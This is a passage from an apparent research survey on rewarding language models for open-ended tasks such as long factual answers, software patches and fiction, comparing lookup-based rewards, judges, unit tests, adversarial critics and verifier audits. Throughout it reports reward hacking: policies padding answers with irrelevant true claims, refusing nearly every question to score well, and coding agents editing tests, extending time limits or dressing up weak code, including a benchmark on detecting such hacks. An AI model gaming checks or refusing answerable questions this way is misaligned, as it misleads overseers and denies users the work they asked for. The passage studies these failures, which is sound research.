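| Precision alone | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
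| All three, heavy detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that combined precision and detail produced the highest precision and added about fifteen supported claims per answer. GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers about 63% of the time. The trained policy had raised both precision and the number of supported claims with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. General facts are easier to get right than specific ones, which would explain why a bonus for detail also raised precision.

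Adding the judge's verdict to the reward reduced the gain from this filler, but precision was 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. The verdict worked less well when the detail weight rose to 0.1, probably because tripling the number of supported claims then adds about 0.11 to the reward, slightly more than the 0.1 for winning the judge's comparison. At a weight of 0.01, the same tripling adds about 0.01. The main reported model was trained without a detail bonus.

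Training on a judge's ratings without a lookup can instead make answers less accurate. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B only on a judge's rating of overall quality. Its AlpacaEval score stayed about the same, but the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding a lookup removes the reward for invented detail, which a judge tends to rate highly. The judge in turn reduces the reward for claims that are true but irrelevant, which the lookup can't detect.

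The win rate averaged 54.4% but varied by question set. It was 65.2% on LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, but only 47.1% on Factory, which has particularly hard questions. "No loss of helpfulness" therefore describes the average better than it describes every kind of question.

### Filler earns more than admitting ignorance

Amatya and colleagues repeated the Meta training with about a tenth of the steps and a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, but the number of supported claims fell. The run was too short to refute the original result, but its outputs show what kind of answer the reward favours.

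When asked to write a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy said it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. If the policy had stopped after saying it had no information, it would have made no claims and scored 0. Even if the judge had preferred that honest answer, the bonus would have been only 0.1.

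That answer came from a run without the judge's term. A second run with the term gave similar results. The judge preferred the policy's answer about a third of the time, so the term added only 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3. In both runs the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. But the policy didn't make such claims more often than the other models that gave long answers. They appeared in 36% of its biographies, compared with up to 46% for the other models. The experiment therefore shows that the policy had an incentive to add irrelevant claims, but only a longer run could show how far a policy follows it.

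### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues removed the partial credit that encourages filler. Their reward, Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer at once, without splitting it into claims, with eight passages from web pages that the researchers collected before training.

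Adding ten true facts about immigration law can't raise an answer's score from 0 to 1, and every added claim risks an error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. This strongly favors shorter answers. With a weak KL penalty, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. KL penalties had failed to stop exploitation in several of the experiments on judges and format checks. This one probably worked because the original model already gave detailed answers, so staying close to it preserved the detail.

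With a suitable penalty, the policy mostly dropped incorrect claims. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Over two sets of long answers, Binary RAR reduced the share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training on VeriScore reduced it to 40.6% but also cut the AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas Binary RAR left that score at 53.9. The researchers mention no relevance verdict in their VeriScore reward, so they may have compared Binary RAR with precision alone rather than with Meta's full formula.

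They also tested which part of the design mattered. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the policy again wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Converting VeriScore to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 did not help either. Apparently the reward has to be binary and apply to the answer as a whole.

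Factual lookups are weakest when no passage addresses a claim. VeriScore rejects a claim if no passage supports it, but Binary RAR accepts it if no passage contradicts it. A letter that cites an invented section of housing law could therefore pass Binary RAR, because a web page is unlikely to say that the section doesn't exist.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu remove searches from training. They assume that a model has learned many facts that it doesn't reliably express, and reward it for expressing them. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims, and look them up in Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They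 also train a small *truthfulness model* on the supported and refuted claims, so that it can score a new claim without looking anything up.

During training, each checklist item counts as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. Recall is the share of all items that are consistent, and checklist precision is the share of items addressed by the answer that are consistent. The truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer, including those the checklist doesn't cover. Smaller terms reward format and general quality and penalise excessive length.

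These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. LongWiki is another set of questions with long factual answers, and the win rate is against the original model's answers on LongFact:

| Factual reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist alone | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
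| Truthfulness alone | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both, with equal weight | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The checklist alone encouraged the policy to include more content, including errors. With truthfulness alone, the policy became cautious, and recall on LongWiki fell by almost half. Using both raised precision by nearly 12 points and recall by 2. The very high win rates are less impressive because they are against a model without instruction training, which is easy to beat. When training started from an instruction-trained model, precision on LongWiki rose from 54.8% to 58.0% and recall from 54.8% to 70.8%.

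The checklist is a verifiable check because Wikipedia supports its items. The truthfulness model is a judge trained on the results of a check, and a policy could find false claims that it scores highly. The checklist can't credit a true fact that never appeared in the eight samples. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to state honestly what it has learned, not to learn new facts. They concede that training within the model's existing knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and rely on the Wikipedia step to limit this.

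### Leaving out the doubtful parts

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses lookups to prepare training examples rather than to compute a reward. Its method, *calibration-aware generation*, applies to models that reason before they answer. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 work best. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to use only the reliable steps. The model learns from these examples to label its own steps and leave the doubtful ones out of its answer.

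In a sample of 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer. A second stage trains smaller models to imitate a larger one already trained with the method.

Luo and colleagues also trained the same models with the two reward-based methods and with training to refuse uncertain questions. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of long answers, the results were:

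| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Training to refuse | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| The same, with the second stage | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

F1 combines precision and recall for each answer. Calibration-aware generation raised precision by 10.6 points but lowered recall by 6.4, and the second stage recovered more than half of the lost recall. The final answers were about 63% shorter than the original model's, so much of the missing text was probably wrong or not a verifiable claim.

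Binary RAR did much worse here than in its developers' experiments. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, the same model's precision was 29.6% after training with Binary RAR, a percentage point lower than before. The two groups used different training questions and different evidence, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Because the results differ so much, a ranking of the methods would mean little.

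### When refusing pays

Binary RAR gives full reward for "I don't know", because a refusal doesn't contradict anything. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B refused 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it mostly refused questions it would have gotten wrong. Refusing every question would have earned more reward, but the KL penalty presumably prevented that.

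Other rewards have tipped over. Amatya and colleagues worked out the incentive in KnowRL, a method for short questions that gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the policy is right with probability $p$, an attempt earns on average

$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

which is less than 1 whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. In four of their training runs, the policy ended up refusing about 97% of questions or more. They also tested a model that KnowRL's developers had released. Its accuracy was 5.71%, up from 2.00% for the model it started from, but this measure leaves out refusals. Out of 500 questions, the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

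In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models without a KL penalty. They gave a long answer 1 point only if reference documents supported every claim, and deducted up to 0.2 if the answer was thin. The share of correct claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The share of fully correct answers rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but a refusal that makes no claims counts as fully correct, and a manual review found that the trained models refused about 30% of these questions.

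The researchers tried two ways to restore the detail. One rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but the judge kept choosing the short ones, possibly because the long ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of all the versions compared.

### Cost, and testing with the training tool

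The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a training run that has to check thousands. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by sending requests in parallel to eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, which occupied 32 H100 GPUs. When Li and colleagues tested VeriScore with parallel requests on 50 answers, they found that it took 10.9 seconds and used 33 searches and about 334,000 input tokens per answer. Li and colleagues' own reward took 2.0 seconds and used no searches and about 1,450 tokens per answer, after a one-time preparation of 20 hours.

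Checking by hand costs an estimated $4 per answer, and the Meta researchers didn't do it. They measured their policy's facts with VeriScore, which had also selected the first training examples and computed the reward. They used different language models for the training and test versions of VeriScore, which helps if the policy has learned one model's quirks. But both versions credit irrelevant claims, a weakness of the method itself, and only the separate win rate revealed those claims. Luo and colleagues are more exposed to this problem because VeriScore supplied both their training labels and their test scores, and GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the test.

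Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five factuality methods, using smaller budgets than the originals, and compared the results on the same tests. None did substantially better than Llama without this training. When they removed claims that a language model had labelled irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. Before this filtering, the highest precision on biographies was 37.4%, from a model that wrote a single short sentence containing 0.6 claims on average.

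### Missing sources and misleading truths

A true claim that no retrieved passage mentions gets the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked their biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. But searching more widely doesn't always help. RewardAgent's factuality agent did worse with live search than with a model's stored knowledge. A lookup will also support a false claim if the page is wrong or out of date. For the tenant, the page might give a notice period that the law has since changed.

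Much of a good letter makes no factual claim. For example, "Try to negotiate before you contest the notice" is advice, so VeriScore would skip it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) includes a reward for the share of claims that a judge considers verifiable, which discourages vagueness but could also lead a model to replace advice with facts.

Some sentences are so obviously true that finding support for them is uninformative. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which studies answers based on supplied documents, filters out such sentences by checking each sentence against the question alone. It also treats copying as a form of reward hacking, because a sentence copied from a source is always supported by that source. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups claims with the same meaning and checks one from each group, so the policy gains nothing by repeating a claim.

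None of these filters catches true statements that mislead. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the policy that Amatya and colleagues trained suggested that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and described her career. The precision term gave this answer 0.67. The tenant's letter could do more harm. Suppose landlords must normally give two months' notice, but only two weeks if the rent is overdue, and this tenant is behind. A letter that gives only the general rule would pass the lookup, and the tenant might ignore a valid notice. The judge could catch the omission only if it had information about the exception.

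## Unit tests and outside validators

Software is a useful example of an open-ended task with a large checkable part, because a computer can run a program and record what it does without any model reading the code. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. It can show that the code behaves correctly on those inputs, but not that other programmers will understand it or that its design suits the rest of the project. The maintainers of open-source projects judge these qualities when they decide whether to *merge* a *patch*, that is, to add a proposed change to the project's main code. Their decisions give an estimate of how much the tests miss.

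### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed tests that human developers had written for the same changes and that the agent never saw. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found that none could be merged without further work.

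Four of the 15 patches had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong. Apart from errors in the main function, these faults were about as common in the patches that failed. Passing the tests was therefore a poor guide to the qualities they didn't measure, although four patches are a very small sample. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

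METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a larger study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before. They were not told who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

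Some of these patches broke other code or did not solve the reported problem, which better tests could have caught. The only problem with others was poor code quality, which usually takes a reader to notice. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review.

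Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a patch to confirm a specific change, so the tests may fail a different but valid solution. METR found such a rejection in only one of the 27 problems it examined, but human reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests of this kind.

### FrontierCode

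Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The benchmark uses programs where it can and a language model for the rest:

| Property | Method | Language model needed? |
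|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Run tests written for the task | Sometimes, to adapt the tests to the names and wording in the patch |
| No damage to existing code, clean formatting | Run the project's own commands | No |
| Useful new tests | Run the agent's tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail | No |
| No unnecessary changes | Limit which files and how many lines may change | Sometimes |
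| Readability and design | Compare the patch with a written criterion | Yes |

The check on new tests lets a program assess something that METR's researchers had to judge by reading. The check is only partial, because a test that fails on the old code for an irrelevant reason also satisfies it.

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other patch earns the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Some of these gating criteria concern style. One task asked for a single function to print all warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The maintainer had made this a blocker. The output was identical, so comparing outputs could not reveal the problem, but if someone later changed the function, only the first line of each warning would change.

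Task writers also try to pass with a deliberately bad patch, then write a valid patch that differs from their own solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. The six models Cognition compared were within 8 points of each other on the old version and nearly 22 points apart on the new one. Because the tasks got larger and the criteria got stricter at the same time, the scores don't show how much of the drop is due to code quality.

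A company can afford 40 hours of a maintainer's time for each of 150 test tasks, but not for each of the thousands of prompts in a training run.

### A critic that chooses what to test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, replace the expert's list of criteria with a second language model, the *critic*, which chooses what to check in each answer. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. The method starts from a strict definition of success, in which an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is correct only if it has every property $c$ in some set $C(x)$. Let $R(x, y, c)$ be 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if not. Then

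$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x, y, c) = \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x, y, c)$$

because one failure makes both sides 0. The right-hand side needs only one check, provided that something can find the property most likely to fail. Finding it is the critic's job. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\kappa$ for the critic, training aims for

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\kappa} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y, c)\right], \quad y \sim \pi(x), \; c \sim \kappa(x, y)$$

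so the policy tries to write answers that survive the check, and the critic tries to choose checks that they fail. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, ten for a biography or eight for a programming problem.
2. The critic reads each answer and picks a likely failure. In a biography, it names one claim and the sentence that contains it. For a program, it writes an input that might produce the wrong result.
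3. An outside validator tests the critic's choice.
4. The policy trains on pairs of answers, one that passed and one that failed. The critic trains on pairs of its own proposals, one that exposed an error and one that didn't. Both use DPO.

The validator also has to check the critic, which could earn reward by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the biography. It first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic named, then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. For code, the critic supplies only an input, and the validator runs both the policy's program and a reference program on it and compares the results. A language model wrote the reference programs, and Wu and colleagues kept those that passed the dataset's existing tests.

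The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on biographies of eight sentences. The policy trained on 120 people, and the test covered 50 others.

| Training signal | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Lookups in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Lookup of every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Lookup of the critic's choices | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

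The critic slightly improved precision with less than a fifth of the lookups, although training and running it also takes compute. FActScore's lookup was both the validator and the test, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the lookup. No one rated whether the claims were relevant, but the fixed number of sentences left less room for filler.

The gains on code were smaller. Wu and colleagues used the critic's method to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,000 problems, and the model's average over a set of coding benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Training with a fixed set of tests on about eleven times as many problems brought the average to 55.9. Training with the critic involved running 192,000 tests, compared with about 7.9 million for the fixed set.

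A critic that keeps learning may widen coverage because it can shift to whatever the policy still gets wrong, unlike a fixed check that every answer already passes. It can also propose tests that nobody had written. In one problem, the policy had to write a program that resized a drawing and filled any new area with blank pixels, but its program erased the whole drawing. Before training, the critic proposed an empty drawing as the test input, which could not expose the error, but after training it proposed a filled drawing, which could.

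Wu and colleagues froze the critic to test whether this adaptation mattered. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the final scores were 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems. The share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error is stronger evidence. It fell from 42.3% to 33.9% when the critic was frozen and stayed above 39% when it was trained.

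In the biography comparison, which used Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to slightly higher precision (82.5% against 81.7%). But correct claims fell from 19.6 to 17.8 per biography, whereas they rose to 21.6 with the trained critic. The policy had partly satisfied the frozen critic by making fewer claims. The validator mattered even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision ended lower than it started.

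The critic can help cover more properties, but only ones that the validator can test. In the tenant's letter, it could pick out the law most likely to be invented. It could also object that the letter sounds cold, but another judge would have to decide whether that was fair, and the critic would earn reward for any unfair objection this judge upheld. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but they tested it only on facts and code.

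### How agents game tests, and how well models notice

METR, like Wu and colleagues, kept its tests or reference programs hidden. But agents in training can often see the tests or change the files that score them, as the policies in the arithmetic task did when they rewrote their own test files. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts reward hacks into 54 types. An agent may edit a test. It may also write code that works only for the test inputs, which a developer can sometimes expose by changing those inputs. Without changing the tests, an agent may extend a time limit instead of speeding up slow code, find the expected answers with a search tool, or add comments that make weak code look careful.

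The TRACE benchmark has 517 records of agents working with users, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth of the original set. The researchers asked the leading models as of January 2026 to find the reward hacking, first in single records and then in groups of five or ten.

GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single records and 63% in groups. These figures are macro-F1 scores, not the share of hacks caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of honest and dishonest records, so 45% suggests the model called most records honest. Claude Opus 4.5 was an extreme case of this error. Every record it flagged contained a hack, but it missed most of the other records with hacks. Its score rose by 34 points in groups of ten.

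The models were much better at spotting changes to tests than at spotting hacks that depended on the purpose of the code, such as manipulated style or misuse of a tool. They often excused a hack because the user in the record had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described it. An agent's account of its work can therefore mislead a judge even when the same record contains evidence of the hack.

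Such comparisons would suit GRPO, which samples answers in groups. But the models identified the type of hack more accurately when most of the group was honest. If a trick spreads during training, honest answers become rare, which would weaken the detector whether it is used in the reward or only for monitoring. TRACE does not test this directly, because its records are synthetic and no policy was trained against the detectors.

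### Which flaws in a verifier do harm

Before training begins, a developer can also examine a *verifier*, meaning any check or judge that computes a reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier audit in which 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted an incorrect patch. Such a figure doesn't show what a policy would learn from the errors. To measure that, they chose a task where a program can compute the true quality of every explanation.

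The task concerns rules that allow or block an agent's actions. Each action has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's level of access, and there are 124,416 possible combinations. The policy explains a decision by citing the features responsible. For example, if a rule blocks any message that contains private data and goes to an outside address, those two features alone decide the case. A program can try every combination to find all the smallest sets of features that settle a decision. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of such a set that the explanation cites. In the example, an explanation that cites all ten features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, and scores 0.33.

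The researchers then damaged this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every answer, but only the damaged one affected training. The table gives the true score after training, measured on 96 cases from rule sets the policy had never seen. The score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

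| Verifier used in training | Flaw | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature with this probability | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Same | 0.641 |
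| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The policy clearly exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. Under both, it learned to cite more features, up to eight or nine out of ten, because neither verifier penalised irrelevant ones. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations used fewer words even as they cited more features, so a length limit would not have prevented this.

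The decision-only verifier failed differently. Almost every answer stated the right decision, so all rewards in a group were equal, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated verifier's scores were more than 0.3 too low by the end, but this did no harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

What separated harmful verifiers from harmless ones was mainly how often they ranked answers wrongly. *Selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. It was 0.504 for decision only, 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.030 for one version of the coarse verifier. The direction of the errors also mattered. A verifier is *optimistic* if it scores answers too high on average and *pessimistic* if it scores them too low. With $s$ for selection error and $u$ for the share of training steps in which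 rewards differed within a group, the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. If $s$ is 0.2 and $u$ is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. A pessimistic verifier wastes good answers, whereas an optimistic one can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to learn.

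The researchers fitted this formula after the first set of runs, and its constants did not fit the results from a second software implementation. There, sufficiency did damage in all ten runs, but the damage was between 0.017 and 0.096 instead of 0.218. The difference between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers reappeared. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

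The LLM judge's good result comes from a narrow task. The judge, a Claude Haiku model, only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program computed the score. Its selection error was 0.090, and the researchers trained against it once. A judge that rates a whole letter can make far more kinds of mistakes.

The audit's result also depends on which examples it includes. The researchers included padded explanations among their test texts, and these exposed the sufficiency verifier's weakness before training. Without them, the verifier could have scored much better. For software, a suitable audit would use pairs of patches that both pass the tests, where a maintainer accepted one and rejected the other. Pass-or-fail tests would score every such pair as a tie, giving a selection error of 0.5.

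## Creative writing: reference texts and countable features

Fiction gives a program even less to test than software does, because a story has no behaviour to compare with an expected result. A program can still catch some faults by counting words, looking for a character or object that the prompt required, and measuring how often a phrase recurs. It can also check for copying by searching published texts for the same runs of words. Continuity is harder to check. A language model can extract names, ages and dates from each scene, and a program can then test whether a woman born in 1950 is thirty in 1980. But this can fail if "Liz" and "Elizabeth" are the same person, or if the narrator is lying. No program can measure voice or surprise, or tell whether a story will move its readers.

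Countable features can fail to show which of two stories readers prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collects stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a shared prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the more popular story, a woman draws back velvet curtains, sings to thunderous applause, and then reaches for the shampoo. In the less popular one, Satan finally defeats God and smears his blood over the walls of an asylum. The stories have 50 and 48 words, so both pass a length check. A grammar check wouldn't separate them either, because both contain mistakes.

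Fein and colleagues read and annotated 50 such pairs. The winners often had an unexpected turn or a clever joke, while many of the losers felt dry. Bad grammar and incoherence turned up in some losing stories but weren't typical of them.

### Training on quality or constraints alone

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Tencent on creative writing prompts. They used a reward model for writing quality, a pass-or-fail test of the prompt's constraints, or both. A language model ran the constraint test, although a program could have tested many of the constraints, such as word limits. WriteEval compares a model's writing with the best of six leading models' answers, and ComplexBench tests combinations of constraints:

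| Reward | WriteEval win rate | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.93% | 74.78% |
| Writing quality alone | 7.95% | 68.42% |
| Constraints alone | 1.24% | 83.94% |
| Average of the two | 6.40% | 73.91% |
| RLMR | 11.56% | 79.04% |

Training on either reward alone made the model worse at the other skill. RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from every story that breaks a constraint, just large enough to push even the best of them a margin $\gamma$ below the group's average. For $n$ stories with rewards $r_i$, of which $k$ break a constraint and the best of those scores $r_{\max}$,

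$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

Suppose three stories score 8, 7 and 4, only the first breaks a constraint, and $\gamma$ is 1. Then $\delta$ is 4, which lowers the first story's score to 4, one point below the new average of 5. Subtracting $\delta$ keeps the order among the stories that fail, which a gate does not, but both methods have no effect once every story passes.

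### Keywords from a reference text

A developer who has a good answer to a prompt can derive more checks from it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, did this at Huawei with a method called RLVRR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini prepares the material for each of 10,000 prompts:

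1. It writes three reference answers.
2. From the prompt alone, it lists the key points that a good answer must address.
3. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the references. These make up about 15% of the text.
4. It writes three to six short Python functions that test whether an answer resembles the reference in features such as length, number of paragraphs and formatting. Each function has a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

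During training, only text matching and the Python functions run. For each key point, a program lists the keywords in the order in which they occur in the reference, repeats included, and does the same for the new answer. It then finds the longest sequence of keywords that both lists contain in the same order, allowing gaps. With $K_z$ for the reference's list and $K_y$ for the answer's, the score for the key point is

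$$\frac{\text{length of the longest shared sequence}}{\max(|K_z|, |K_y|)}$$

The content reward averages this over all key points, using the best-matching reference for each. The final reward averages the content and style rewards.

Suppose the keywords in a reference story are, in order, *letter, brother, storm, letter*, and those in a new story are *letter, storm, brother*. The longest shared sequence has two words, so the score is 2/4. A story that contains the reference's full sequence but repeats the keywords until it has sixteen matches scores only 4/16, so repeating keywords doesn't help.

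Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler formula, the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the answer. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as with no content reward (18.1), because the policy wrote very long answers to fit in more keywords. They also attribute the drop to the formula ignoring word order. But the formula also removes the penalty for repetition, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

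The table compares RLVRR with other ways to train two Qwen2.5 models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the reference answers word for word. BLEU measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
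| Supervised, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU as reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini marking a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR beat both judges by two to three points and beat supervised training on ten times as many examples by about one point. It also needed little computation. Each training step took 0.71% longer than with random rewards, compared with 8.28% longer with the reward model. Preparing the data cost about $21.

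The result is weaker evidence about creative writing than the phrase "open-ended generation" suggests. None of the five benchmarks is specifically about fiction. For the smaller model, nearly three-quarters of the lead over the reward model comes from the two benchmarks that test constraints, IFEval and FollowBench. GPT-4.1-mini judged the general writing, and it may share some preferences with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the references.

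An answer to a factual question has probably left something out if it lacks the reference's keywords, but a story may lack them because it has a better idea. If the references for a ghost story all involve a widow and a mirror, a comic story told by the ghost could score 0 for content. Even with full marks for style, its reward would then be 0.5, which is less than a dull retelling of a reference would get.

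Using several references helps only if they differ. Using one reference instead of three lowered the average by only 0.4 points, perhaps because three answers by the same model were similar, or because the benchmarks left little room for different answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that the content reward implicitly captures tone, but one- or two-word keywords are weak evidence of tone.

### Rubrics rewritten as programs

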